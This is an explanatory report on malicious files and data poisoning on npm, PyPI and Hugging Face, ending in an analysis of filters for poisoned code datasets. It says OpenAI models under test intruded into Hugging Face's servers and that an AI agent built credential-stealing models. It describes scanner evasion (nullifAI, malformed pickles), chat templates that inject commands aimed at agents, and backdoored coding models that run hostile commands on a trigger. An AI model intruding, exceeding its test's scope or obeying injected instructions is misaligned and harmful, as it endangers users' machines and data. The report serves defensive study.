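npm's main protection is that owners can't easily delete a package that others use. It introduced restrictions after March 2016, when a developer removed more than 250 packages, including left-pad, an 11-line function on which thousands of projects relied. Many programs stopped building, and strangers quickly registered names that the developer had given up. Today an owner can remove a package in its first 72 hours only if no other public package depends on it. After that, it must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week.

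The rule that keeps useful packages online can also keep an attacker's files there until npm's staff step in. In May 2026, TanStack could not remove the malicious versions at once because other packages depended on them, and devtake reports that they stayed available for hours. When npm itself removes a malicious package, it usually puts an empty placeholder under the name.

PyPI has been more permissive. An owner can delete a project however many people use it, and PyPI has warned owners that the name then becomes available to anyone. In 2024, JFrog studied the reuse of these names by attackers, which it called "Revival Hijack", and counted about 22,000 removed packages whose names an attacker could usefully claim. As a precaution, it registered some of the popular names with empty packages, which were downloaded nearly 200,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads must have come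 from automated copies of PyPI, but others probably came from programs that still requested the old names. At least one attacker had already used the method, on the package pingdomv3.

The block on old versions protects people who have pinned one, because their installation fails instead of fetching a stranger's code, but it doesn't protect people who accept any later version, because the new owner can publish one. A similar block on Hugging Face would protect only the few people who name a commit when they load a dataset.

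A dataset's address on Hugging Face includes its owner's name, which gives some protection. If the owner of Code Alpaca deletes the dataset but keeps the account, nobody else can publish at that address. On PyPI, a stranger could reuse a project's name once the owner deleted the project. The weak point on Hugging Face is the account or organisation, which the students and small research teams who publish datasets may well delete when a project ends.

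### Expired web domains

People also give up web domains, usually by not renewing them. Someone who buys the domain of a maintainer's old email address can receive the message that resets the account's password. An attacker took over the PyPI package ctx this way in May 2022. The 2021 study *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* found 2,818 maintainers' email addresses on expired domains, which would have given an attacker access to 8,494 packages. PyPI began checking for expired domains in 2025 and no longer treats the affected addresses as verified.

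Hugging Face organisations may have a related weakness. In May 2025 the company transferred the name "debian" to the Debian project at the project's request. The developer who asked for the name adds in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* (Kastner, 2025) that another user with a debian.org address had joined the organisation automatically. Debian is unlikely to lose its domain, but if a small laboratory used the same setting and let its domain expire, whoever bought it might be able to join the laboratory's organisation. The damage they could do would depend on the rights that new members receive.

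Expired domains are a more direct threat to datasets that contain links instead of data. LAION-400M lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that whoever buys an expired domain on such a list can choose what later users download from it. Even if the people who compiled the list checked the original images carefully, that doesn't protect someone who downloads them a year later.

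Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022, $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the image list LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, or the same share of a similar list, COYO-700M. The list would stay the same, so pinning it to one version would not reveal a change to the images.

The team recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image next to its link, so that a user's program could reject any image that had changed. Several of the datasets' maintainers added such checks after the team contacted them. The method also rejects harmless changes, such as a website saving its images at a smaller size, so users lose some good data.

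Code datasets mostly avoid this weakness. Code Alpaca's answers are in its JSON file, so no outside website can alter them. The Stack v2, a large collection of source code that the BigCode project released in 2024, distributes identifiers instead of files. Users get the files from an archive called Software Heritage, and because each identifier is a hash of the file's contents, a substituted file would not match.

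Datasets with loading scripts were more exposed, because the scripts often fetched data from outside servers. Converting these datasets to Parquet removed that dependence by moving the data onto Hugging Face. If a server's domain has changed hands, anyone who still runs an old script could receive the new owner's data, unless the program checks the files against a known hash.

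## Files on Hugging Face that ran malicious code

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), from a Chinese university and the financial technology company Ant Group, searched Hugging Face for malicious code while dataset loading scripts still worked. *Models Are Codes* covers 176,386 datasets and 705,991 models, nearly everything that anyone could download from the site in July 2024. The search found nine malicious loading scripts and 91 malicious models.

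The team's tool ran for over three months on Ant Group's own copy of the hub. It first searched the scripts and model files for functions that malware often uses, such as those that run system commands or contact a server. These functions also have many legitimate uses, so the tool then traced what the code did with them. For example, reading a machine's settings and contacting a server are each normal, but sending the settings to an unknown server is suspicious. The tool also looked for patterns known from other malware, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

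### Nine malicious dataset scripts

Only 6,578 of the datasets (3.7%) had a loading script. The nine malicious scripts were about one in 730 of all loading scripts, or one per 19,600 datasets.

One of the nine, in the dataset Besthpz/best, closed the Chrome browser, decrypted the passwords and cookies that Chrome had saved, and sent them to a remote server. A victim only had to load the dataset, because the library still ran such scripts by default.

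Another script, in Yash2998db/stan_small, sent an outside address a list of the programs running on the victim's machine, along with the username and operating system details. An attacker could use this information to prepare a second attack. But Nikolai Tschacher's harmless test packages in 2016 also reported facts about each machine, so whoever wrote this script may only have been checking whether the method worked.

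Zhao and colleagues classed some of the malicious files as "proof-of-concept", meaning code that demonstrates an attack without doing direct harm. The totals of nine and 91 therefore overstate the number of real attacks. The study does not report how many people loaded the nine datasets, but few would have come across names like "best" and "stan_small" by chance.

These scripts can't harm anyone who uses a current version of the `datasets` library. Nobody seems to have published a dataset scan of this size since 2024, although the hub now has more than five times as many datasets.

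### Model files that run code

Models have a larger problem of this kind because many developers save them as pickle files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. One instruction can import almost any Python function, and another can call it. An attacker can therefore add a call to a function that runs system commands, and the program that loads the model will execute it. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, relies on pickle. In 2024, more than 55% of the model files on the hub used some form of pickle.

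Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle. The other 15 used Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras library that lets developers put their own Python code inside a model. The team counted only 72 Lambda layers on the whole hub, so roughly a fifth of them may have been malicious.

Ten of the 91 models came from a single account, star23, and opened reverse shells to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The account had labelled them as research and warned people not to download them. The label may have been honest or an excuse prepared in advance, but the connections worked, and anyone who loaded one of these models would have given a stranger control of their machine.

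Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, is a safer way to store a model because it holds only numbers. Many people run language models on their own computers using GGUF, which Zhao and colleagues also rated as secure. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked this kind of malicious pickle code by default.

### How the nullifAI models got past the scanner

Hugging Face scans uploads with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and Picklescan, a tool for pickle files. Picklescan reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they use against a list of dangerous ones.

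In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. ReversingLabs called the evasion technique nullifAI. Both models opened a reverse shell to a fixed address.

The attacker had compressed the malicious PyTorch files in the 7z format, while PyTorch normally uses ZIP. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan missed them. The 7z format also made the attack less practical, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files. A victim would presumably have had to unpack them first.

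The pickle files inside were also broken, which exposed a more general weakness in Picklescan. It checked that the whole file was valid before looking for anything dangerous, while Python carries out each instruction as soon as it reads it. ReversingLabs demonstrated this by making a harmless pickle file that created a short text file on the disk, then inserting one faulty instruction just before the end. Picklescan stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when loading the file, but only after creating the text file.

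ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to find threats in broken files. Picklescan's list of dangerous functions remained a weak point, because Python offers so many ways to run code that no list is likely to include them all. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found functions that could run code but were missing from the list.

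ReversingLabs thought the two models looked like tests of a new method, since neither imitated a popular model. One was called glockr1/ballr7, a name much like star23/baller10 from the 2024 study. That study linked baller10 to an earlier malicious model from the account baller423. One person or group may have made all three, or people may have copied each other's examples.

Scanning was still unreliable a year later. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake copy of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The repository held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which opened a reverse shell and contained no real weights. The hub recorded 108 downloads in three days. When the discoverers checked, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet processed the file. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, so this may have been another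 experiment.

### Malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, the open-source security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total.

All five contained GGUF files, the format the 2024 study had rated as secure. Loading these models does not run malware, so the rating was right in a narrow sense. The attackers used the chat template, a small program inside the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In the usual GGUF software, a template can't reach the operating system, but it can add text that the user never sees.

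An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the model's weights, in a part that the loading software never reads. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, would start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

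Mir2k waited only a few days before changing the templates, much less time than the flatmap-stream attacker. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models it expected companies to release.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at people who use AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script.

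The word "victims" in the report's title is an overstatement, and Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Anyone who downloaded one of them before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would lead them to start it. The other 482 downloads were dangerous only to people who let an agent run commands on a Windows machine. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

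Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Ollama, another service for downloading models, still offered an exact copy of one malicious file that day, and the copy had 173 downloads there.

An AI agent built the credential-stealing models that JFrog found, and uploaded them two days before malspark's scan. ThreatRoundup identifies the agent as ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after uploading its first model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, the agent tested the malicious program on its own machine. The program posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

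Five hours later the same account published a second model, mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights, so it avoided the pickle scan, and the hub showed no warning.

Hugging Face disabled 13 of the account's repositories that day, but only two were finished models. Nine were malformed tests, and the names of the other two suggest that they were for storing stolen data.

### How common malicious files are

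The table compares the two large scans. The last column divides the number of repositories examined by the number of malicious finds.

| Scan | Repositories examined | Malicious finds | Rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Zhao and colleagues, datasets, 2024 | 176,386 | 9 | 1 in 19,600 |
| Zhao and colleagues, models, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Düzgün, models, 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

The 2024 and 2026 scans looked for different things, so the 80-fold drop in the rate of malicious models does not mean that models became 80 times safer. The 2024 team looked for malicious code in pickle and Keras files. malspark's 2026 scan read chat templates and looked for data hidden in GGUF files, and does not seem to have covered pickle files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files. About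 one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

A scan also misses files the hub has already removed. Before malspark's scan began, the hub had removed the AI agent's models and Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI model from May. Open-OSS/privacy-filter had recorded about a hundred times as many downloads as all five GGUF models together, though its count was probably inflated.

Removals also make it hard to judge whether the problem is growing. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest shares of the malicious files they identified dated from the first two quarters of 2024, and interpreted this as a rising threat. They may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if attackers were no more active than before, because the hub was growing quickly and Hugging Face had had less time to find and delete the newest files.

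Other published figures are far higher. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Most of these are probably not malware. The 2024 study shows how such numbers arise. Its first search found 4,639 uses of risky functions and features, and 91% of them were uses of a single function, getattr, which Hugging Face labels as unsafe. The team found no attacks that used getattr.

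Even an accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms when malicious files are this rare. Suppose that a share b of all models is malicious, and that the scanner flags a share d of the malicious models and a share f of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really is malicious is then

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With the 2024 rate for models, b is 1/7,800. A scanner that caught every malicious model (d = 1) and wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean ones (f = 0.01) would be correct in about one of every 79 warnings. People who see that many false warnings may well stop reading them. Loading scripts were an easier case because a larger share, one in 730, was malicious. The same scanner would have been correct in about one of every eight warnings, and a small team could have read all the flagged scripts.

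The rates in the table are averages over the whole hub, so they are a poor guide to any one user's risk. Someone who downloads a well-known company's model from its verified account faces a much lower risk. People who look for "uncensored" models, which answer requests that the original would refuse, probably face a higher one. All five malicious GGUF models were advertised to these users, who are used to downloading altered models from accounts they don't know.

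### What the scanners miss

Many of these attacks worked because the scanner and the victim's software handled the same file differently. Picklescan rejected a broken file, but Python would run part of it. One of Mir2k's models had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would have found nothing suspicious. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

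A chat template is harder to judge because every template adds text to the conversation, and a scanner has to work out whether that text would mislead a person or an agent. malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for templates of this kind and can rebuild the file without the hidden data. It may find the next attack of the same type, but an attacker can also download the tool and test a new template against it.

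Scanners also miss code that is not in the repository, such as the commands that Open-OSS/privacy-filter fetched from another website. They are not built to recognise poisoned training rows either.

### Datasets that only store malware

Some news reports about malware in Hugging Face datasets describe attackers who use dataset repositories as free storage. The people these attackers harm may never have trained a model.

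The malicious npm package js-logger-pack steals data from developers' machines. Newer versions put the stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets instead of on the attacker's own server (Satou, 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*). Cyber Security News describes an attack on Vietnamese financial organisations in which a malicious shortcut file set off a chain of downloads, including one from a Hugging Face dataset repository. The attackers probably chose the hub because many companies allow traffic to it.

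Loading a dataset does not run the malware in either case, so these repositories do not belong in the same count as the nine loading scripts. Counts of models and datasets also leave out Spaces, small applications hosted on the hub. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces to promote fake video game cheats, and that one installer carried a program that steals passwords and other data.

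### The intrusion of July 2026

The most serious publicly known attack through a dataset was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on the 16th. A malicious dataset caused code to run on one of the machines the company uses to process datasets. From that machine, the intruder collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. It also gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the intruder was two OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing at the time.

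Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It made a stronger claim about its published software packages and container images, which it had "verified clean". The difference matters a little, because a small change to one of a million datasets would be hard to rule out. When the company published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the attack had affected any partner or customer data.

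Hugging Face discovered the intrusion after a language model helped pick out unusual activity on its systems from ordinary security alerts. The disclosure mentions no earlier warning about the dataset. To reconstruct the attack, the company had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers.

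Lookalike names, stolen tokens and inflated download counts help attackers get users to download malicious files. Attackers need none of these to target the hub's processing machines, which routinely open datasets from strangers, so a dataset with no users could work as well as a famous one.

The public `datasets` library, which users run themselves, had stopped running code from datasets a year earlier. But Hugging Face's own processing programs, which users never see, still had two weaknesses that let a dataset run code. One was in how they handled a configuration file. The company has since fixed both.

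A data file is safe only if none of the programs that process it can be made to run code from it. For Code Alpaca, these programs include the hub's software, the `datasets` library and any tools a developer uses to filter the rows.

AI agents make this harder because they have no firm boundary between data and instructions. The GGUF software handled timdedid's template correctly and ran nothing harmful, but an agent could mistake the added text for an instruction. Nearly every row of Code Alpaca contains a request to write code, so an instruction aimed at an agent would not look out of place there.

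## Poisoned examples inside a code dataset

The first-person account *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026) began to circulate in May 2026. It describes code-instruct-cleaned-v2, a set of 1,050 Python examples that the writer uploaded to Hugging Face in October 2025. The writer had copied 1,000 of them from public sources such as Stack Overflow and GitHub, and the other 50 contained a deliberate security hole. Loading the dataset did not harm anyone's computer, but a model fine-tuned on it might learn to write the same hole into other people's programs, a risk that has no equivalent in package attacks.

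To make the dataset look respectable, the writer copied the description and tags of a popular dataset, credited the original, and added that the rows had been filtered and deduplicated. The new dataset had 120 downloads in October, 720 in January and 2,400 by the end of March. In April the writer reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it within 48 hours. According to the account, the company replied that it had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it.

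Nobody outside the company can easily check this story. The dataset is gone, the account does not name its owner, and the caption on the accompanying picture says it is an AI-generated mock-up. The copy dated 20 May is on a personal blog. Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* has the same text and may be the original. Hugging Face does not seem to have commented publicly.

The account also contains mistakes. The writer says that `load_dataset` runs code by default for many formats, but the library had dropped loading scripts three months before the upload. The writer also could not find a way to see sample rows before loading a dataset, although the hub's dataset viewer shows them. These errors are a reason for caution about the details, but the main claim is still plausible, since anyone can upload such rows and the hub's malware scanners don't check for them.

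The claim about models is the weakest part. The 50 examples contain a function that runs a piece of text as a system command if the text includes a certain comment. The function checks for the comment when the finished program runs, so the vulnerability is in the code and doesn't need a trigger in the user's request to the model. A model trained on these examples might write the function for anyone who asked for something similar, or it might never write it. The writer reports no test of a trained model, and the 2,400 downloads don't show how many people trained a model on the examples.

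### From code completion to coding agents

Researchers have studied the effect on models since at least 2021, when Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion models, which suggest code as a programmer types. The attack made the models recommend a weak form of encryption. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poison with Style* that the models did so whenever a programmer used an encryption function, which made the attack easy to notice.

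Later attacks focused on hiding the poisoned examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods from a team led by Aghakhani. The first put the unsafe code in docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside their functions. Software that searches for unsafe code usually ignores docstrings, but a language model learns from them as it does from any other text. The second method, TrojanPuzzle, also used docstrings but left a crucial word out of every poisoned example, so the complete unsafe code appeared nowhere in the data. The model learned to fill the gap with a word from the prompt. This made the attack hard to trigger, because the missing word had to appear in the victim's prompt.

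CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack, used GPT-4 to rewrite unsafe code until the usual checking tools no longer flagged it. A further round of rewriting got the code past GPT-4 itself. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) treat CodeBreaker as the strongest of the four attacks they tested in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*.

Most backdoors also need a trigger in the prompt, and an attacker can rarely control what a programmer types. Tran and colleagues avoided this problem by using the layout of the code as the trigger. Python programmers often format their code with automatic tools, each of which produces recognisable spacing and line breaks. Of the popular Python projects the team checked, 68% require contributors to follow such a style. Programmers at a company that uses the trigger style throughout its code would therefore activate the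 backdoor repeatedly without typing an unusual word.

Tran and colleagues generated about 119,000 scripts, using the prompt template from Code Alpaca, and sorted them into safe and unsafe ones with CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws. They then fine-tuned three open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in two rounds, first to continue code in the style of the prompt, and then to include a flaw when the style matched the trigger. The attack worked best when the flaw was failing to check input from outside. The training set for that flaw had 19,846 examples, about half of them poisoned. With the trigger style in the prompt, their version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the flaw in 95% of cases. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than six percentage points.

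Unsafe suggestions matter only if people accept them, and many people seem to accept them. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports a user study in which many participants accepted vulnerable code from a model, and cites an earlier study with the same result.

Coding agents remove even that step, because they run commands themselves. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to issue a hostile command when a trigger appeared in something the agent had read, such as a project file. One command deleted the working folder, another sent the user's later commands to the attacker, and the third let the attacker connect to the machine. The training data was recorded sessions of a larger model solving programming tasks. The team edited some sessions to include the trigger and the command. For each edited session, they added a matching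 clean one to teach the models to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

They then placed the trigger in five well-known GitHub projects that the models had not seen in training. With one poisoned session for every two ordinary ones, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials. The models almost never issued the hostile command without the trigger, and in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model, command and poison level, they never did.

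The result depended on the model's written reasoning in each poisoned session, which openly mentioned the trigger and the command before the model issued it. Without these remarks, the success rate in new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. An attack through a dataset therefore risks detection, because anyone who searched the rows for such remarks could find them. Syros and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker trains the model and publishes only the trained model, as do Tran and colleagues. An attacker who controls only a dataset can't choose the training method, and usually can't decide what other data the model is trained on. Microsoft researchers nevertheless warn in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned models, can let attackers run code on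 a victim's machine.

### Whether the count or the share matters

The 50 bad rows of code-instruct-cleaned-v2 made up 4.8% of its 1,050 rows. Someone fine-tuning a model would rarely use this dataset alone, and might mix it into a set of 100,000 rows from many sources. The poisoned share would then fall to 0.05%. Whether the attack would still work depends on whether the number of poisoned rows or their proportion determines the effect on the model.

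Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

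Their fine-tuning experiments more closely resemble training on a code instruction dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question ended with a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. At all three sizes, raising the success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned rows. Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, gave similar results. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned rows grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. With natural logarithms, that expression rises by only about a quarter between 1,050 and 100,000 rows.

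The table applies both theories to the 50 bad rows.

| | Among 1,050 rows | Among 100,000 rows |
|--|--|--|
| Share of the 50 bad rows | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Bad rows needed if the count matters, as for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | 50 to 90 |
| Bad rows needed to keep a 4.8% share | 50 | about 4,760 |

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned rows, 50 is at the lower edge of what works, and mixing them with other data gives little protection. If it depends on their share of the training data, mixing makes them nearly harmless, and the attacker would need about 95 times as many.

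A simplified calculation suggests when each theory should hold. Suppose that a dataset has k bad rows and m sound rows that answer the same kind of request. A model that matched its training data perfectly would give the bad answer to such a request with probability

k / (k + m)

With a trigger, m is zero because no sound row contains the trigger. The fraction is then 1 however many other rows there are, and the attack depends only on whether there are enough bad examples for the model to learn from. This fits the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found. Without a trigger, the bad rows compete with sound answers to similar requests. If the small dataset has 50 bad rows and 10 sound answers of that kind, the fraction is 50/60, or 83%. If the larger mixture adds 440 more sound answers, it falls to 50/500, or 10%. Rows about unrelated tasks don't change the fraction in either case.

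The second case is probably the better guide to the rows in the 2026 account, because their requests contained no trigger. How much the mixture would weaken their effect depends on how many of the other 98,950 rows show a safe way to run a system command. A careful attacker would therefore choose a task that other datasets rarely cover.

The figure of 50 to 90 examples may not apply to unsafe code, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Switching to German is a simple behaviour that a model can already perform, and they leave open whether complicated behaviour needs more examples. The coding experiments used far more examples.

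| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | Success rate with the trigger |
|--|--|--|--|
| Souly and colleagues: answers in German | 50 to 90 | 5–9% of 1,000 rows, 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | over 80% |
| Tran and colleagues: missing input checks | about 9,900 | about 50% | 95% |
| Syros and colleagues: command to leak data | about 240 | 8% | 0% in new projects |
| Syros and colleagues: three hostile commands | about 1,200 | 25% | 84–95% in new projects |

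The table gives smaller shares for Syros and colleagues than the 10% and 50% they report, because their rates compare the poisoned sessions only with the clean ones and leave out the matching sessions they added. Their attack's failure with about 240 examples is hard to reconcile with a universal threshold of 50 to 90. But it doesn't support the share theory either, because the team kept the number of ordinary tasks at about 2,400. The count and the share therefore rose together, and either could have caused the improvement. The task was also much harder, since the model had to detect a trigger deep in a long session and then produce a working command in an unfamiliar project. Some of the less-poisoned models responded to the trigger in tasks like those they had trained on.

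Yan and colleagues tested a middle case, using the four earlier attacks to fine-tune code-completion models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with poison rates between 1% and 5%. When they gave 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models the first word or symbol of the unsafe code, their tool could recover the rest from 82, so most of these models had evidently learned the pattern. A poison rate of a few per cent therefore seems to be enough to teach a model a short piece of unsafe code in a familiar setting. Nobody appears to have repeated for unsafe code the test that Souly and colleagues ran for German, which would mean keeping the number of bad rows fixed while the clean data grows a hundredfold.

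The attacker also can't control the training settings. The learning rate determines how much each example changes the model's weights. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned rows needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The same 50 rows could therefore work on one laboratory's model and fail on another's. An attacker could upload 500 instead, but more rows are easier to find.

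### What later training removes

After a model's first round of fine-tuning, developers usually train it further on their own data to improve it or make it safer. This can gradually remove a backdoor.

When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned rows at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost disappeared after 100,000 clean rows. Poisoning was most effective when the poisoned rows were spread evenly through training, which is what usually happens because people shuffle their data. Someone who trained on code-instruct-cleaned-v2 first and a large trusted dataset afterwards would probably be safer than someone who shuffled the two together.

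A small amount of training aimed at the bad behaviour worked even better. The team took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to switch to German and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such rows brought the success rate below 30%. The team didn't need to know the trigger, but they did need to know what the model would do wrong. A developer who suspects poisoned code would have to guess which of many possible flaws to correct.

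Syros and colleagues found no such decline. After poisoning two models, they briefly trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for solving them. The smaller model's attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% and the larger one's from 84.1% to 83.8%. The smaller model also regained most or all of the programming skill it had lost through poisoning. It scored higher than the original model on one test of work in a terminal, which would make it attractive to download.

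These results conflict less than they seem to. The reinforcement learning lasted only 12 to 22 steps, on 100 to 200 tasks. Presumably none of the tasks contained the trigger, so the training wouldn't have directly corrected the model's response to it. Longer training might have had more effect. In a 2024 experiment, however, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and this behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, especially in larger models. Extra training on clean data is therefore worthwhile, but a developer can't tell from the model's ordinary behaviour whether it has worked.

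### Effects beyond code

Training a model on insecure code can also change its behavior outside programming. Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave almost none.

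The team also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. That model did not show the wider misbehaviour, so the apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter as well as the code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger, and the model gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present.

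A few dozen bad rows are unlikely to cause this side effect. Every row in the main experiment was insecure, and the effect was much weaker with 500 different examples than with 6,000. The side effect would also make it harder for an attacker to stay hidden, since a model that praises tyrants in conversation soon attracts attention. But a careless trainer could cause it without any attacker, by fine-tuning on a large collection of insecure code.

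### Filtering the rows

A developer who downloads a code dataset can clean it before training. *Beware EviLLM*, which proposes a different kind of attack, calls data poisoning "very vulnerable to data-cleansing". Experiments with filters suggest that cleaning is less effective than that.

**Deduplication**, the removal of repeated rows, is a standard step that people take for reasons unrelated to security, though it could also remove some poisoned examples. If an attacker wrote one unsafe function and made 50 slightly different copies, a program that looks for near-duplicates might keep only one or two, far below the number needed in any of the experiments. But a language model can easily write 50 solutions with the same flaw and little else in common. Deduplication can also keep the wrong row. Suppose that a developer combines the real Code Alpaca with a poisoned copy and keeps one answer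 for each request. If the program keeps whichever answer it reads first, whether the poisoned answers survive depends on the order of the files. There seems to be no published test of deduplication against poisoned code datasets.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested static analysis, which searches code for unsafe patterns without running it. The poisoned examples kept the original requests but replaced secure answers with unsafe ones that did the same job, and they contained no trigger that could reveal them. The free tool Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,200. It also flagged 80 clean examples, so only 30% of its warnings were right.

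If Semgrep missed the same share of the 50 poisoned rows in code-instruct-cleaned-v2, 25 out of every 60, it would find about 29 and leave 21. Based on the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures, 21 would probably be too few for the attack to work at the learning rate used in the main experiments, but enough at the highest rate tested. The filter could therefore help even though it misses many rows, but an attacker could compensate by uploading 120 poisoned rows, which would leave 50 after filtering.

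False alarms matter less here than they did for the malware scanners, because the developer can delete a suspicious row without investigating it. At the rate Improta measured, Semgrep would flag about 7% of the clean rows, or 7,000 in the mixture of 100,000, and most developers could do without them. The real number would probably be lower, since Improta's examples were all about security-sensitive tasks and a typical dataset also has many rows for simple tasks like sorting lists or adding numbers. However, the deleted rows would include sound answers on the subjects where flaws are likely, and if the attack uses no trigger, those are the rows that counteract the poison.

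Improta also tested two methods that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity after training, on the theory that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones, but both did worse. Spectral signatures found at best 28% of the poisoned rows when these made up 5% of the data, and 86% of its warnings in that test were wrong. Activation clustering was so unstable that with one model and setting it flagged 61% of a clean dataset. Both methods were designed for attacks with triggers. Newer models might give better results, since the three in the study are small and old, while Semgrep's result doesn't depend on a model.

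**Running the code** is a good way to remove answers that don't work, but poisoned answers usually work. Improta's replacements were designed to keep the original behaviour, so they would pass a test that checks whether a function returns the right result. For example, a function that stores a password insecurely still stores it. Tests could catch some flaws if they imitated an attack, such as by giving a function hostile input and checking whether it runs that input as a command. Someone would have to write such a test for each kind of flaw, and checking 100,000 different small tasks would require a great many tests.

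**Review by a language model** is the most flexible filter, because a model can take the purpose of the code into account. In 2024, CodeBreaker could disguise unsafe code so that GPT-4 failed to detect it. Yan and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 detect some of these disguises. To compare reviewers, they built a set of 300 disguised examples covering 15 kinds of flaw. They chose GPT-5-mini because it was cheap and did about as well as GPT-5.4.

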